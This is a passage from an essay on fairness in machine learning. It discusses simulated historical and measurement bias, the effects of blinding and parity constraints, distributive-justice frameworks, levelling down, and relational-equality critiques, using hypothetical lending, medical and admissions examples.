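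Label bias is harder to rule out here because the file has only two income bands, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Ten bands would allow a stricter test. But even if the ten points didn't fall on a straight line, that would show only that the clerks weren't equally lenient at every income, or that men and women really differ. No such test can count against the idea that the clerks were accurate, because real differences between men and women need not follow any pattern.

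### Simulating bias

In a simulation, the researchers decide what is true. Castelnovo and colleagues built a generator that creates imaginary people from a few equations, and Baumann and colleagues published a revised version a year later. As in the earlier equation for historical bias, R is a resource such as salary, and A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Each person also has a second characteristic Q, such as the part of the city they live in. In slightly simplified notation,

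R = −h₁A + noise

S = αR − γQ − h₂A + noise.

S is a score such as a person's true tendency to repay, and the true outcome Y′ is 1 if S is above a threshold. The parameters α and γ set how much R and Q matter, while h₁ and h₂ set the historical bias on the resource and on the outcome.

Measurement bias enters when the model sees a proxy for one of these quantities:

recorded R = R − m₁A + noise

recorded S = S − m₂A + noise.

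The recorded outcome Y is 1 if the recorded S is above a threshold. To create representation bias, the researchers remove members of the disadvantaged group, either at random or so that only those with the least R remain. To create omitted variable bias, they hide R from the model. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues released the code publicly as *BiasOnDemand*. It can generate a data set with, for example, a historical bias of 2 on the resource and a measurement bias of 1.5 on the outcome.

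The equations have the same problem as the bank's file. Substituting S into the last one gives

recorded S = αR − γQ − (h₂ + m₂)A + noise.

The historical bias h₂ and the measurement bias m₂ affect the records only through their sum. If the random error is the same, h₂ = 3 and m₂ = 0 produce the same recorded outcomes as h₂ = 0 and m₂ = 3.

Biases on the resource R are easier to tell apart when the outcome records are accurate. Historical bias on R makes the group less likely to repay, whereas a biased proxy for R does not. The college could test its entrance exam for bias by checking whether rural students who scored 72 graduate as often as city students who scored 82. Equal graduation rates wouldn't prove that the exam is biased, though, because the data would look the same if rural students were less able but made up for it with extra work that nobody recorded.

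### Twenty-five data sets

Castelnovo and colleagues combined five historical scenarios with five data conditions. The historical scenarios were no bias, bias on R, bias on the outcome, bias on both, and a disadvantage in R offset by an advantage in Q. The data either were sound, had measurement bias on R, had measurement bias on the outcome, lacked R, or had too few members of the disadvantaged group because the researchers had removed some at random.

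The researchers trained three random forests (models that combine the predictions of many decision trees) on each of the 25 data sets. The first used all the available data, including the protected attribute. The second was blinded. The third used all the data, but the researchers then adjusted its decisions to satisfy demographic parity. The table gives the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, in percentage points, for six of the data sets. The figures in brackets are the percentages of predictions that matched the true outcome.

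| Bias in the data | All data | Blinded | Parity enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 (86.4) | 0.1 (86.4) | 0.0 (86.4) |
| Measurement bias on the resource | 0.8 (81.2) | 7.4 (81.1) | 0.5 (81.2) |
| Historical bias on the resource | 12.6 (86.7) | 12.9 (86.6) | 0.0 (85.5) |
| Historical bias on the outcome | 11.2 (86.5) | 0.1 (85.5) | 0.0 (85.5) |
| Measurement bias on the outcome | 11.2 (83.3) | 0.1 (84.5) | 0.0 (84.3) |
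| Historical bias on the resource and measurement bias on the outcome | 25.1 (84.0) | 13.1 (84.9) | 0.1 (83.7) |

In the fourth and fifth rows, historical bias on the outcome and measurement bias on the outcome produced the same gaps, to a tenth of a point, for all three models. Removing the gap lowered accuracy by a percentage point when the difference was real and raised it by about a point when the difference was an error in the records. A real bank could not make that comparison, because it would not have the true outcomes.

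Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Castelnovo and colleagues ran each combination once and left averaging over many runs to later work. In one data set with no historical bias and no R, where the expected gap is zero, the model that used all the data had a gap of 1.2 points. A rise from 0.8 to 7.4 points is far too big to dismiss as chance, but a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 83.7% could be.

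Overall accuracy can also hide what a correction does to a small group. With historical bias on both the resource and the outcome, enforcing parity lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. When the disadvantaged group was also under-represented, the loss was only 0.9 points, mostly because the adjustment affected fewer people. But the accuracy gap between the groups grew from 4.2 to 6.5 points. Castelnovo and colleagues conclude that a small loss of overall accuracy doesn't show that a correction is harmless, since protected groups are often minorities.

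### When blinding helps and when it hurts

The effect of blinding depended on the type of bias. With measurement bias on the resource, blinding raised the gap from 0.8 to 7.4 points, because correcting the biased proxy requires the protected attribute. With historical bias on the resource, it left the gap almost unchanged (12.6 and 12.9), because the outcome depended on group membership only through R, which the model already had. With historical bias on the outcome, it removed nearly all the gap, because neither R nor Q differed between the groups and the blinded model had no other input that distinguished them.

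So to predict what blinding will do, the bank has to know both that a gap is historical and which recorded variables reflect the difference.

Blinding did worst in a data set where the groups had almost equal outcomes. The disadvantaged group had less R but an offsetting advantage in Q, and neither model had data on R. The model given each person's group had a gap of 9.8 points, while the blinded model had a gap of 27.1. The blinded model had data on Q but no way to adjust for the group difference in R.

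Baumann and colleagues studied blinding in more detail with a simulation of college admissions. They generated 100,000 people for each scenario, trained the models on two-thirds of them and tested on the rest, and raised the strength of the bias in steps from 0 to 9. When SAT scores accurately reflected a real difference in skills, blinding had no effect at any strength. When the groups had equal skills but the scores were biased, the model given each applicant's group could correct for the bias with a slight loss of accuracy. The blinded model lost more accuracy and produced unequal results for the groups on every fairness measure in the study.

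In this simulation, blinding was harmful only when the scores were inaccurate. An admissions officer who can't tell whether her scores are accurate might still choose blinding because it seems neutral. A better reason would be the belief that applicants' origin should never affect a decision, whatever the consequences for accuracy or group outcomes.

The other corrections also had drawbacks when the difference in skills was real. Demographic parity reduced accuracy more as the historical bias grew, and it widened the gap in true positive rates. True positive rate parity reduced accuracy only slightly and brought the admission rates closer together, but it widened the gap between groups in the share of admitted applicants who were suitable. The impossibility theorems predict this kind of conflict.

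### Correcting biased labels

In the lending simulation, Baumann and colleagues made the repayment records increasingly unfair to women while men and women remained equally creditworthy. Of the corrections they tried, only blinding and demographic parity worked, and neither uses the recorded outcome to compare the groups. The others equalise some kind of error, which they measure against the faulty records.

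Suppose the clerks were lenient and the bank enforces true positive rate parity using its file. In the file, 64 of the 80 men recorded as punctual have high incomes, as do 61 of the 70 women. If the bank lent only to people with high incomes, its measured rates would be 80% for men and 87% for women, and the model would fail the test, although its real rate is 87% for both. Judged by the file, the most accurate way to pass is to lend to about 11 of the 30 low-income men as well. The model would then pass the bank's own fairness audit, even though none of the low-income women would get a loan and they are just as likely to repay as the low-income men.

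Demographic parity worked perfectly in the lending simulation partly because of how the researchers had programmed the bias. They lowered every woman's recorded score by the same amount on average, so a lower cut-off for women could cancel the effect. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this and test a more complicated bias in a supplement to their paper, which Baumann (2025) reprints in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. In that test, the clerks are harsher with women on low salaries and more lenient with women on high salaries. Demographic parity still equalised the approval rates but did little for the other fairness measures, because moving the cut-off for all women can't correct errors that go in opposite directions for different women.

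Blinding corrected this more complicated bias too, but it also relied on the assumption that neither R nor Q differed between men and women, so a blinded model could not learn to treat them differently. A real bank's data might include browsing histories or job titles that reveal an applicant's sex, and a blinded model could reproduce the clerks' bias through those.

Neither correction is reliable when only part of the gap is false. In the last row of the table from Castelnovo and colleagues, the groups really differed in resources and the labels exaggerated the difference. Blinding reduced the gap from 25.1 to 13.1 points, close to the 12.6 points that the full model showed with correct labels. It seems to have removed most of the false part and left the real part. Parity removed both, and its predictions were slightly less accurate than with no correction. Someone might still prefer parity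 if the real part of the gap was itself unjust.

### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

A constraint normally makes a model fit its data less well, which can be an advantage if the data are biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that requiring true positive rate parity can sometimes recover the most accurate possible model from badly biased data.

Suppose 60 of 90 women with promising applications would repay, but two-thirds of those 60 are missing from the bank's file. The file then contains 20 promising women who repaid and 30 who did not. A model that minimises its errors on this file will refuse every woman, including the promising applicants. True positive rate parity rules that out unless the bank also refuses every man, which would cause far more errors if men make up enough of the file. The best remaining option is to approve the promising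 applicants of both sexes.

The theorem assumes that the two groups contain equal shares of promising applicants and that the best model makes mistakes at the same rate for both. It also assumes that the bias affects good payers at random and that there is plenty of data. If the disadvantaged group is no more than a quarter of the population and the best model is wrong less than a third of the time, the constraint works no matter how strong the bias is.

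The constraint also works if clerks mark some punctual women as late at random. The women still recorded as punctual are then a random sample of all punctual women, so a model's true positive rate for women is the same in the file as in reality. Baumann and colleagues found that the same constraint failed with biased labels, but the errors in their simulation were not random. Lowering everyone's score by a similar amount mostly changes the labels of people near the threshold, so the women still recorded as punctual were unusually good prospects. The lenient clerks cause a different problem by adding men who did not pay on time to the list of those who did.

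Blum and Stangl also say that demographic parity fails under all their forms of bias. This is true when people are missing from the data. Suppose 70 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women would repay, but half the women who would repay are missing. A perfect model then approves 70% of the men in the data and only 54% of the women, so demographic parity would rule it out. The argument does not apply when clerks only change labels, because all the women are still in the data. A model that approves equal shares of men and women in reality then also does so in the data. Demographic parity therefore recovers the best model under the same conditions as true positive rate parity, which fits its success in the simulations.

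These results depend heavily on the assumption that the groups are really alike. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption for some settings by citing evidence that certain crimes are about equally common across groups whose arrest rates differ greatly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any data distribution, but only if the most accurate model is already fair and robust in a technical sense. Someone who thinks the bank's gap is real can accept both theorems and still deny that they apply to the bank.

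Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They started with data in which both groups had equal outcomes, then added label and selection bias in varying amounts. Models with a fairness constraint could be more accurate than unconstrained ones when tested on the unbiased data. Wick and colleagues argue that researchers often blame biased labels for unfairness, then use the same labels to measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data and that one of the proposed methods assumed the unlabelled data were fair.

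*ABCFair* (2024) provides some evidence from real data, using a school performance data set that has both a biased and an unbiased label. The researchers trained models on the biased labels and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Fairer models were less accurate when judged by the biased labels but more accurate when judged by the unbiased ones. The methods that had seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy did worse when judged by the unbiased labels. This supports the theory in a case where a better label exists. It doesn't show how often biased labels explain the lower accuracy of fairer models elsewhere, since few data sets have a second label to check.

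### Evidence from outside the file

A small audit can answer a question that 200,000 more records could not. If the clerks were lenient, 10 of the 80 men recorded as punctual paid late. An auditor who checked 40 of those 80 entries, chosen at random, against account statements would then expect to find five mistakes, and would have about one chance in 2,000 of finding none.

This requires a more reliable source to compare the records with. The study of the health-cost algorithm used medical records, but no court has a complete list of crimes, so the best available check on arrest data may be an independent estimate of how common an offence is in each group. An audit of loan decisions can cover only people who received loans, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

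How an organisation collected its data can also help identify the bias in it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a system to choose which parents to audit and falsely accused thousands of them of fraud. The system treated people without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. Favier and colleagues report that its training data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people were quicker to report foreigners than Dutch citizens for the same conduct, foreigners were overrepresented among the offenders in the data, though no one could tell this from the tips alone.

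In a short demonstration paper, Baumann and colleagues say they hope their generator will help others develop systems that detect and identify types of bias. Such a system would need audits or information about how people collected the data, because no algorithm can determine from the bank's file alone which of the two histories produced it.

Even if the clerks were shown not to be at fault, that would not show that the gap was historical bias. In the simulations, it counts as historical bias because the researchers gave the parameter that name. The equation for R would be the same if members of one group had less money because they had freely chosen lower-paid work. A luck egalitarian would then see nothing to correct, though the gaps and the accuracy figures would not change.

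## Whether the cause of a group difference settles which fairness rule to use

Suppose the bank learned from audits and outside research exactly why fewer women than men repaid on time. It could then choose a fairness rule by applying a revised rule that Hertweck and colleagues tested. Where there is no measurement bias, the revised rule calls for demographic parity if and only if the groups had equal potential and injustice made them unequal. Hertweck and colleagues rejected it because of two imaginary cases.

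### Pollution and a perfect test

In one case, a severe congenital disorder causes great pain and an early death. Children in the green and orange groups have the same risk of it at conception, but the risk rises if the mother breathes in certain pollutants during pregnancy. Because employers discriminate against green women, more of them are poor and can afford to live only near the chemical factories that emit the pollutants. As a result, more green children have the disorder. The groups had equal potential and a gross injustice caused the difference between them, so demographic parity is the right choice under the rule.

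Doctors can prevent the disorder with an expensive therapy during pregnancy, but it causes a migraine about once a month. The therapy is worth this side effect for a child who would otherwise have had the disorder. The doctors have a test that predicts the disorder with perfect accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 pregnancies in each group, and 50 green children and 10 orange children would have the disorder without the therapy.

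| Policy | Green pregnancies treated | Orange pregnancies treated | Children left with the disorder | Healthy children given migraines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 50 in each group | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Treat 30 in each group | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Treat 10 in each group | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Following the test violates demographic parity, since five times as many green mothers get the therapy. Hertweck and colleagues argue that it is still just, because nobody has even a weak claim against it. The therapy makes a child who would have the disorder better off and any other child worse off, so every way of achieving parity would make somebody worse off and nobody better off.

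This argument doesn't require anyone to lose for someone else's sake, unlike the utilitarian argument that parity lowers total welfare. A utilitarian would let some people lose if others gained more, which many people find objectionable.

One objection is that the example is unusual because the therapy harms the healthy. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many decisions in the fairness debate can also harm some of the people they favor. A university may be too demanding for a student it admits, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a worse record. Another objection is that efficiency alone would have produced the fair result. Hertweck and colleagues answer that a theory still has to explain why the efficient result is fair here, and the cause of the difference doesn't explain it.

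The side effects and the perfect test still matter. If the therapy were harmless and free, doctors could satisfy demographic parity by treating everyone. If they had only 30 courses, the 60 children who needed one would have competing claims. Even then, giving each of the 60 the same chance would send about 25 courses to green mothers and 5 to orange ones, which would satisfy true positive rate parity but not demographic parity.

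A more realistic example supports the same conclusion. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes a public employment agency that offers training to people it expects to be still unemployed in six months. Suppose that, without training, 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would still be unemployed then, that the difference is due to employers discriminating against women, and that the agency has 60 places. With accurate predictions, it gives 20 places to men and 40 to women. Under demographic parity, it gives 30 to each, so ten women who need training miss out and ten men who would have found work anyway take their places.

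If men and women had equal potential, the rule requires parity in training, which adds to the harm that discrimination has already done to women. At the bank, an unjust disadvantage makes women less likely to get a loan, and parity at least helps offset that. The same kind of cause can therefore support opposite policies, depending on whether the disadvantage weakens people's case for the benefit, as with a loan, or strengthens it, as with training.

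### Rescue drones

Hertweck and colleagues use their other case to argue that parity can be right even when no injustice caused the difference. A flood hits a crowded city and its thinly populated suburbs. Most orange people live in the city and most green people in the suburbs. A model decides where to send rescue drones to save as many lives as possible. A drone is much more likely to rescue someone in the city, so the model sends few to the suburbs until most people in the city are safe. An orange person is perhaps ten times as likely to survive as a green one.

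Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness calls for parity here, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody should have to die because they live where there are few neighbours. They then change the example so that none of the rule's conditions hold. Some people are now born with a disposition to live in cities or suburbs, so the groups lack equal potential, and nobody pressures anyone to move. The groups live apart only because people have a slight innate preference for neighbours from their own group, which the economist Thomas Schelling showed can be enough to separate groups over time.

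One objection is that saving more lives matters morally. Hertweck and colleagues reply that concern for fairness will sometimes conflict with maximising a total. They would treat the number of lives saved as a matter of efficiency and balance it against fairness, so the best model would fall somewhere between maximising rescues and full parity. They admit this case is less robust than the pollution case.

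How convincing it is depends a lot on the numbers. Suppose everyone in the city is orange, everyone in the suburbs is green, equally many people are stranded in each, and there are 55 flights. If a flight saves ten people in the city or one in the suburbs, sending every drone to the city saves 550 people. Giving both groups equal chances would mean sending 5 flights to the city and 50 to the suburbs, which saves 50 people in each. Few of us would accept 450 more deaths to make the chances equal. If a flight saves three people in the city or two in the suburbs, sending every drone to the city saves 165 people and equal chances saves 132, so a partial move towards equal chances is much easier to defend.

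The argument also supports equal chances for individuals more directly than it supports parity between groups. If half of each group lived in the suburbs, green and orange people would have the same overall chance of rescue, and demographic parity would hold. But the model would still leave the suburbs until last, and people there would have the same complaint. The two ideals coincide in the original example only because the groups live apart. The example still works as a counterexample, since parity would be a reasonable aim there without any past injustice.

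### Counting benefits and harms

Hertweck and colleagues conclude that we should judge a fairness rule partly by how the resulting decisions distribute utility, meaning the benefit or harm to the people affected. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a framework in which a decision-maker has to specify how good or bad each outcome is for people, which groups to compare, who has an equal claim to the benefit, and what pattern a just distribution should follow.

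For a yes-or-no decision, the first choice comes down to four numbers. In the bank's case, they are the value to the borrower of a loan repaid on time (w₁₁), a loan paid late (w₁₀), a refusal for someone who would have repaid on time (w₀₁) and a refusal for someone who would have paid late (w₀₀). If the chosen pattern is equality, the groups' average utilities must match among people with equal claims:

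E(U | J = j, A = man) = E(U | J = j, A = woman),

where U is utility and J is the feature that determines people's claims.

The usual fairness tests are special cases of this framework. Demographic parity results if everyone has the same claim and a loan is worth the same to people who can repay it as to people who can't (w₁₁ = w₁₀ and w₀₁ = w₀₀). True positive rate parity results if only the claims of people who would repay on time count. The framework resembles Heidari and colleagues' earlier model, but it allows patterns other than equality and any values for the four outcomes.

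Those values can reverse the case for parity. Using its original model, the bank approved 80 men, of whom 72 repaid on time, and 60 women, of whom 54 did. Suppose the bank equalises approvals by lending to 20 of the 40 women it had refused, chosen at random. On average, 8 of them repay on time and 12 pay late. Suppose also that a loan repaid on time is worth 1 to the borrower and a refusal is worth 0.

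| Harm of paying late | Average for men | Average for women, original model | Average for women after 20 more loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

If paying late does little harm, equal approvals make women slightly better off. If it leads to heavy fees or a ruined credit record, equal approvals make women much worse off and widen the gap between the sexes. Both results hold whatever caused the original gap.

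Baumann and colleagues give the example of a new drug that cures cancer but causes some patients side effects that need further treatment. They score the outcomes in years of healthy life lost: 0 for a cure without side effects, −0.4 for a year of untreated cancer and −0.8 for a cure with side effects. A patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p has an expected score of −0.8 × (1 − p) with the drug. This is better than −0.4 only if p is above 50%, so the hospital treats exactly those patients.

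Members of a minority are more likely to have side effects because the clinical trials included too few people like them, so the hospital treats fewer minority patients. Demographic parity would require treating minority patients for whom the drug does more harm than good, such as someone with p = 30%, whose expected outcome would fall from −0.4 to −0.56. If the hospital also treated fewer majority patients, both groups would be worse off. The unrepresentative trials are a good reason to run new ones, but the drug would be no safer for the people who would receive it under parity.

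Someone still has to choose the numbers, and Baumann and colleagues accept that this is difficult in practice. But a bank that uses demographic parity has already assumed that every loan is equally good for the borrower, and writing the numbers down lets other people challenge them. The framework also does not cover theories such as Nozick's, which judge a distribution by how it came about.

### Equality, enough or the worst off

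Kuppler and colleagues compared common fairness metrics with theories of distributive justice and found little overlap. They could connect the metrics only to equality of opportunity and luck egalitarianism. No metric corresponded to sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough, or to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The metric called sufficiency is unrelated to sufficientarianism. Maximin, the most demanding way to favour the worst off, requires making their position as good as possible.

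These views can disagree even about a simple choice. Suppose a job centre can run one of three support schemes. The figures show how well off jobseekers would be afterwards, on a scale where 5 is enough to live on. Each figure covers a third of the men or a third of the women.

| Scheme | Men | Women | Lowest figure | Share with at least 5 | Averages (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | None | 3, 3 |
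| B | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 5, 5 | 2 | Five-sixths | 6, 4 |
| C | 4, 4, 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | Half | 5, 5 |

A strict egalitarian chooses scheme A, where everyone has the same. A sufficientarian chooses scheme B, where the most people have enough. Someone who accepts maximin chooses scheme C, where the worst off do best. They could agree completely about why some jobseekers were worse off to begin with and still disagree about which scheme to choose.

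The choice can change if the centre looks only at group averages, as Baumann and colleagues do. Their sufficientarian test requires each group's average to reach the threshold. Only scheme C passes, although half the jobseekers under C have too little to live on, compared with a sixth under B. Two years later, three of the four researchers explained what is wrong with such tests.

### Approximate justice

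*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) points out that theories of distributive justice usually concern what individuals should get, while fairness metrics compare groups. If every individual got exactly what justice required, there would be no unfairness for a group metric to detect. But real systems make mistakes, and these may fall mainly on one group. On this account, group metrics detect unfair patterns in the departures from a just distribution, but don't test whether the distribution itself is just.

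Two examples show why both tests are necessary. Suppose a teacher should give every student in a class a B, but gives a C to everyone from a small minority. Grades vary little overall, so the class looks close to equal, yet all the errors affect one group. Now suppose a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin. Men and women get loans at the same rate on average, so a group metric shows no disparity, but half the people who should get a loan don't.

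What counts as a departure depends on the theory. For a sufficientarian, a departure is a person left without enough, so the centre should compare the share of each group that falls short. Under maximin, it could compare how likely members of each group are to be among the worst-off 5% of the whole population. Hertweck and colleagues imagine six people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. Under maximin, it makes no difference who earns which wage, because the lowest is always 10 euros. But if the three lowest earners all belong to a marginalised group, the distribution seems wrong in a way that it would not if the groups alternated from the lowest wage to the highest.

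For a sufficientarian, scheme B comes closest to the ideal, but all the people it leaves without enough are women. Hertweck and colleagues say that weighing the two tests against each other is a moral question. They mention the option of making the group test a condition and then choosing the best remaining distribution. Applied strictly, this would select scheme A, in which nobody has enough, because it is the only scheme where the shares of men and women with enough are equal. They recognise this danger and suggest that one could instead require a minimum share of each group to have enough. If the minimum were 60%, scheme B would pass.

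### Levelling down

A strict egalitarian prefers scheme A to scheme C, although everyone is worse off under A. This is an old objection to egalitarianism. In Kuppler and colleagues' version, two people receive either 1 and 10 units or 1 unit each. A strict egalitarian chooses the second option, although it makes nobody better off.

Some egalitarians reply that equality is good in itself, so scheme A is better in one respect. Most add that welfare matters too, which lets them prefer C overall. This reply defends egalitarianism well as a moral view, but it doesn't defend software that equalises a rate between groups without considering anyone's welfare.

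In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that such software routinely levels down. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it detects 60 of 100 future cases in Black patients and 80 of 100 in white patients. The developers flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises detection in that group to 70 but leads to some unnecessary scans. They judge that going further would produce too many false alarms. They can still equalise the rates by missing ten more cancers in white patients, but this does not help Black patients.

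Fairness methods usually select the most accurate model that satisfies an equality constraint. Changing the model's least certain decisions closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy, and both groups contain some of those decisions. The method therefore raises one group's rate and lowers the other's, which developers rarely intend.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each case, enforcing equality raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced the average detection rate of every group. Developers can easily miss such losses because fairness reports tend to give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

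Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" only for losses that aren't needed for anyone else to gain. If a college has 200 places, it can admit more rural applicants only by admitting fewer city ones, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply to the fall in the city admission rate. A hospital does level down if it misses more cancers in white patients, because this frees no resource that Black patients need.

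Levelling down can serve a further purpose. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County in Oregon, to hasten equal marriage, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Many gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, which denied Black residents the benefit they had sought. A developer might similarly hold back a model's performance to press a company into fixing it for everyone. But when a toolkit lowers a rate automatically, the change does not in itself serve such a purpose, and someone would have to give the reason separately.

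Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum rate for every group. A model that detects 70 of 100 cancers in Black patients and 80 of 100 in white patients meets a minimum detection rate of 70%, and making it worse for white patients gains nothing. In a demonstration with census data, they raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, and they reported results only for the data used to fit the model.

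Like a minimum level of accuracy, a minimum rate can leave a gap between groups. Kuppler and colleagues would object to that gap because they see no reason why anyone should deserve a higher chance of error than anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that this objection ignores the harm done by the extra errors needed to close the gap. Their reply seems decisive in cancer screening. A minimum approval rate can also harm the people it is meant to help. In the lending example where paying late costs 2, a bank that raised women's approval rate to 80% would make women worse off without affecting men.

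### Metrics that preserve or transform inequality

In a 2021 article on European non-discrimination law, the same three researchers had sorted fairness metrics into bias-preserving and bias-transforming, based on how they treat existing inequality. A model that predicts every recorded outcome correctly always passes a bias-preserving metric. For example, it passes separation because it makes no errors in either group. The same model may fail a bias-transforming metric, such as demographic parity.

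The researchers recommended bias-transforming metrics where the law aims to change unequal conditions rather than only treat people alike. The distinction helps a bank notice a choice it might otherwise make by default. If the bank tests only for separation, it accepts the recorded gap in repayment as a basis for lending.

The names can mislead because they describe what happens to the gap in decisions, not the gap in people's lives. An employment agency that predicts unemployment perfectly passes the bias-preserving test and gives women twice as many training places as men, which should reduce the inequality between the sexes. Demographic parity, the transforming metric, would leave more of that inequality in place. The pollution case works the same way. When a decision gives help to people who need it, giving more to the group with greater need may be the best way to reduce the difference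 in need.

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues would therefore keep the prediction accurate and put the moral correction into the rule for allocating benefits. Their 2022 paper, *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, calls fairness a property of the prediction and justice a property of the allocation principle. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* points out that the same prediction need not always lead to the same decision. A bank could accept that a single mother has a 50% chance of repaying on time and offer her a smaller loan or a longer term, instead of pretending that her chance is 80%.

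This division of labour works well if decision-makers apply a just rule. If a lender approves everyone above a cut-off, nobody makes the correction. The division also doesn't settle what to predict. For example, even an accurate forecast of health costs was the wrong basis for choosing patients who needed care.

### What the cause still contributes

Nobody can work out who benefits without first knowing whether the records are correct. The doctors' test in the pollution case is a just one only because it identifies the disorder correctly in both groups. If it instead predicted recorded diagnoses, and clinics near the factories missed half the cases, it would deny the therapy to green children who needed it. Kuppler and colleagues therefore assign measurement and representation bias to the people who build the prediction, and historical bias to those who set the allocation rule.

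Causes also matter to some views about who has an equal claim. In Baumann and colleagues' framework, a luck egalitarian bank cannot decide who has an equal claim without knowing how far borrowers are responsible for their situation. A sufficientarian agency doesn't need to know this, because it helps people who lack enough, whatever the reason. Baumann and colleagues also require the groups being compared to have at least a weak causal connection with the outcome, so that nobody treats a chance difference between arbitrary groups as an injustice.

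Approximate justice also depends on causal assumptions. In the example of the six wages, Hertweck and colleagues stipulate that the groups have roughly equal talent and motivation and that unequal opportunities explain the pattern. Without those assumptions, three people from one group might earn less because they have different preferences about work, and under some theories nothing would be wrong with the pattern. A group metric can show where the shortfalls are concentrated, but calling the pattern unjust requires a view about how it arose.

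Binns recommends choosing fairness measures by examining the sources of unfairness in each setting. This is still good advice if the sources inform the choice but don't settle it. They also show who ought to act. In the pollution case, knowing about the factories gives the government a reason to stop the emissions and the discrimination, and it gives green families a claim against the polluters for the cost of the therapy and for the migraines, though it doesn't change which mothers the doctors should treat.

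## Objections from relational equality and from non-egalitarian views

Demographic parity, minimum rates and maximin all compare what people get, such as loans, therapy or training places. Some egalitarians think these comparisons miss a kind of wrong that has little to do with who gets what. Other critics object that the comparisons rely on the assumption that unequal shares are unjust, which many reasonable people do not accept.

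### Ranking people as superior and inferior

Silva recalls an exercise that Jane Elliott, a teacher in Iowa, ran with her class in the days after Martin Luther King's assassination. Elliott divided her pupils by eye colour, told them that blue-eyed people were cleaner and smarter, gave the blue-eyed children five extra minutes of play and barred the brown-eyed children from the playground equipment. If she had given everyone the same playtime but kept telling the class that blue-eyed people were better, the brown-eyed children would still have had a serious complaint.

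Relational egalitarians can explain that complaint, because they think equality is about people standing as equals and not only about how goods are distributed. Elizabeth Anderson made the best-known case for this view in 1999, and Kong draws on her later work to distinguish three kinds of social hierarchy. In a hierarchy of esteem, a society honours some groups and stigmatises others. In a hierarchy of standing, its institutions give some groups' interests more weight. In a hierarchy of domination, some people hold arbitrary and unaccountable power over others. Laws, norms and habits sustain these hierarchies, so one person's prejudice against green eyes would be unfair but would not create a hierarchy.

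Kong uses this account to explain a distinction the researcher Kate Crawford drew in 2017. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds opportunities or resources from a group, and representational harm when it reinforces a group's subordinate position. Kong thinks distributive equality explains what is wrong with allocative harm but not with representational harm. She divides representational harm into four kinds.

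| Harm | Example | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Translation software turns gender-neutral Turkish sentences into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse" | Esteem |
| Demeaning | Photo software labels Black people as gorillas | Esteem |
| Erasing | A search for "lesbian wedding" returns mostly heterosexual weddings | Standing |
| Reifying (treating a social category as fixed by nature) | Airport scanners make staff classify each traveller as male or female, and often flag nonbinary people | Standing |

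The philosopher Iris Marion Young described a similar combination in 1990 under the name "cultural imperialism". A dominant group treats its own experience as normal, which makes other groups invisible, but it also marks them as different, which makes them stand out. Kong sees both effects in image classifiers that recognised Western wedding clothes but mistook South Asian ones for chain mail.

Someone who accepts "what you see is what you get" might defend the translation software on the grounds that most doctors are men. Kong replies, following the philosopher Erin Beeghly, that a stereotype can do harm even if it is statistically accurate, because it conveys a message about who belongs in positions of power. Someone could therefore object to an accurate image search for "CEO" without making any claim about women's potential or about why so few of them ran companies.

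Many cases involve both kinds of harm. A group of LGBTQ video makers sued YouTube, alleging that its software had flagged harmless videos as adult content because they contained words such as "gay" or "transgender". If the allegation is true, the makers lost advertising income, and YouTube treated ordinary facts about them as obscene. Repaying the income would correct only the first wrong. Kong therefore follows the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued that justice requires both redistribution and recognition, and that neither reliably brings about the other. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, applies relational equality to software used before trial to predict whether defendants are dangerous. Kong reads Zhang as holding that relational equality is enough, and worries that a purely relational theory would lead people to neglect lost jobs and income.

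Kong goes too far when she says that errors unconnected to structural inequality raise no core moral issue. She gives the example of an insurer that wrongly predicts that drivers of red cars will have more expensive accidents, which she regards as mainly an economic problem. But a careful driver who is charged more because her car is red pays for a risk she doesn't pose. Although people don't look down on drivers of red cars, the arguments from responsibility and merit against the bank's lenient clerks apply in her case too.

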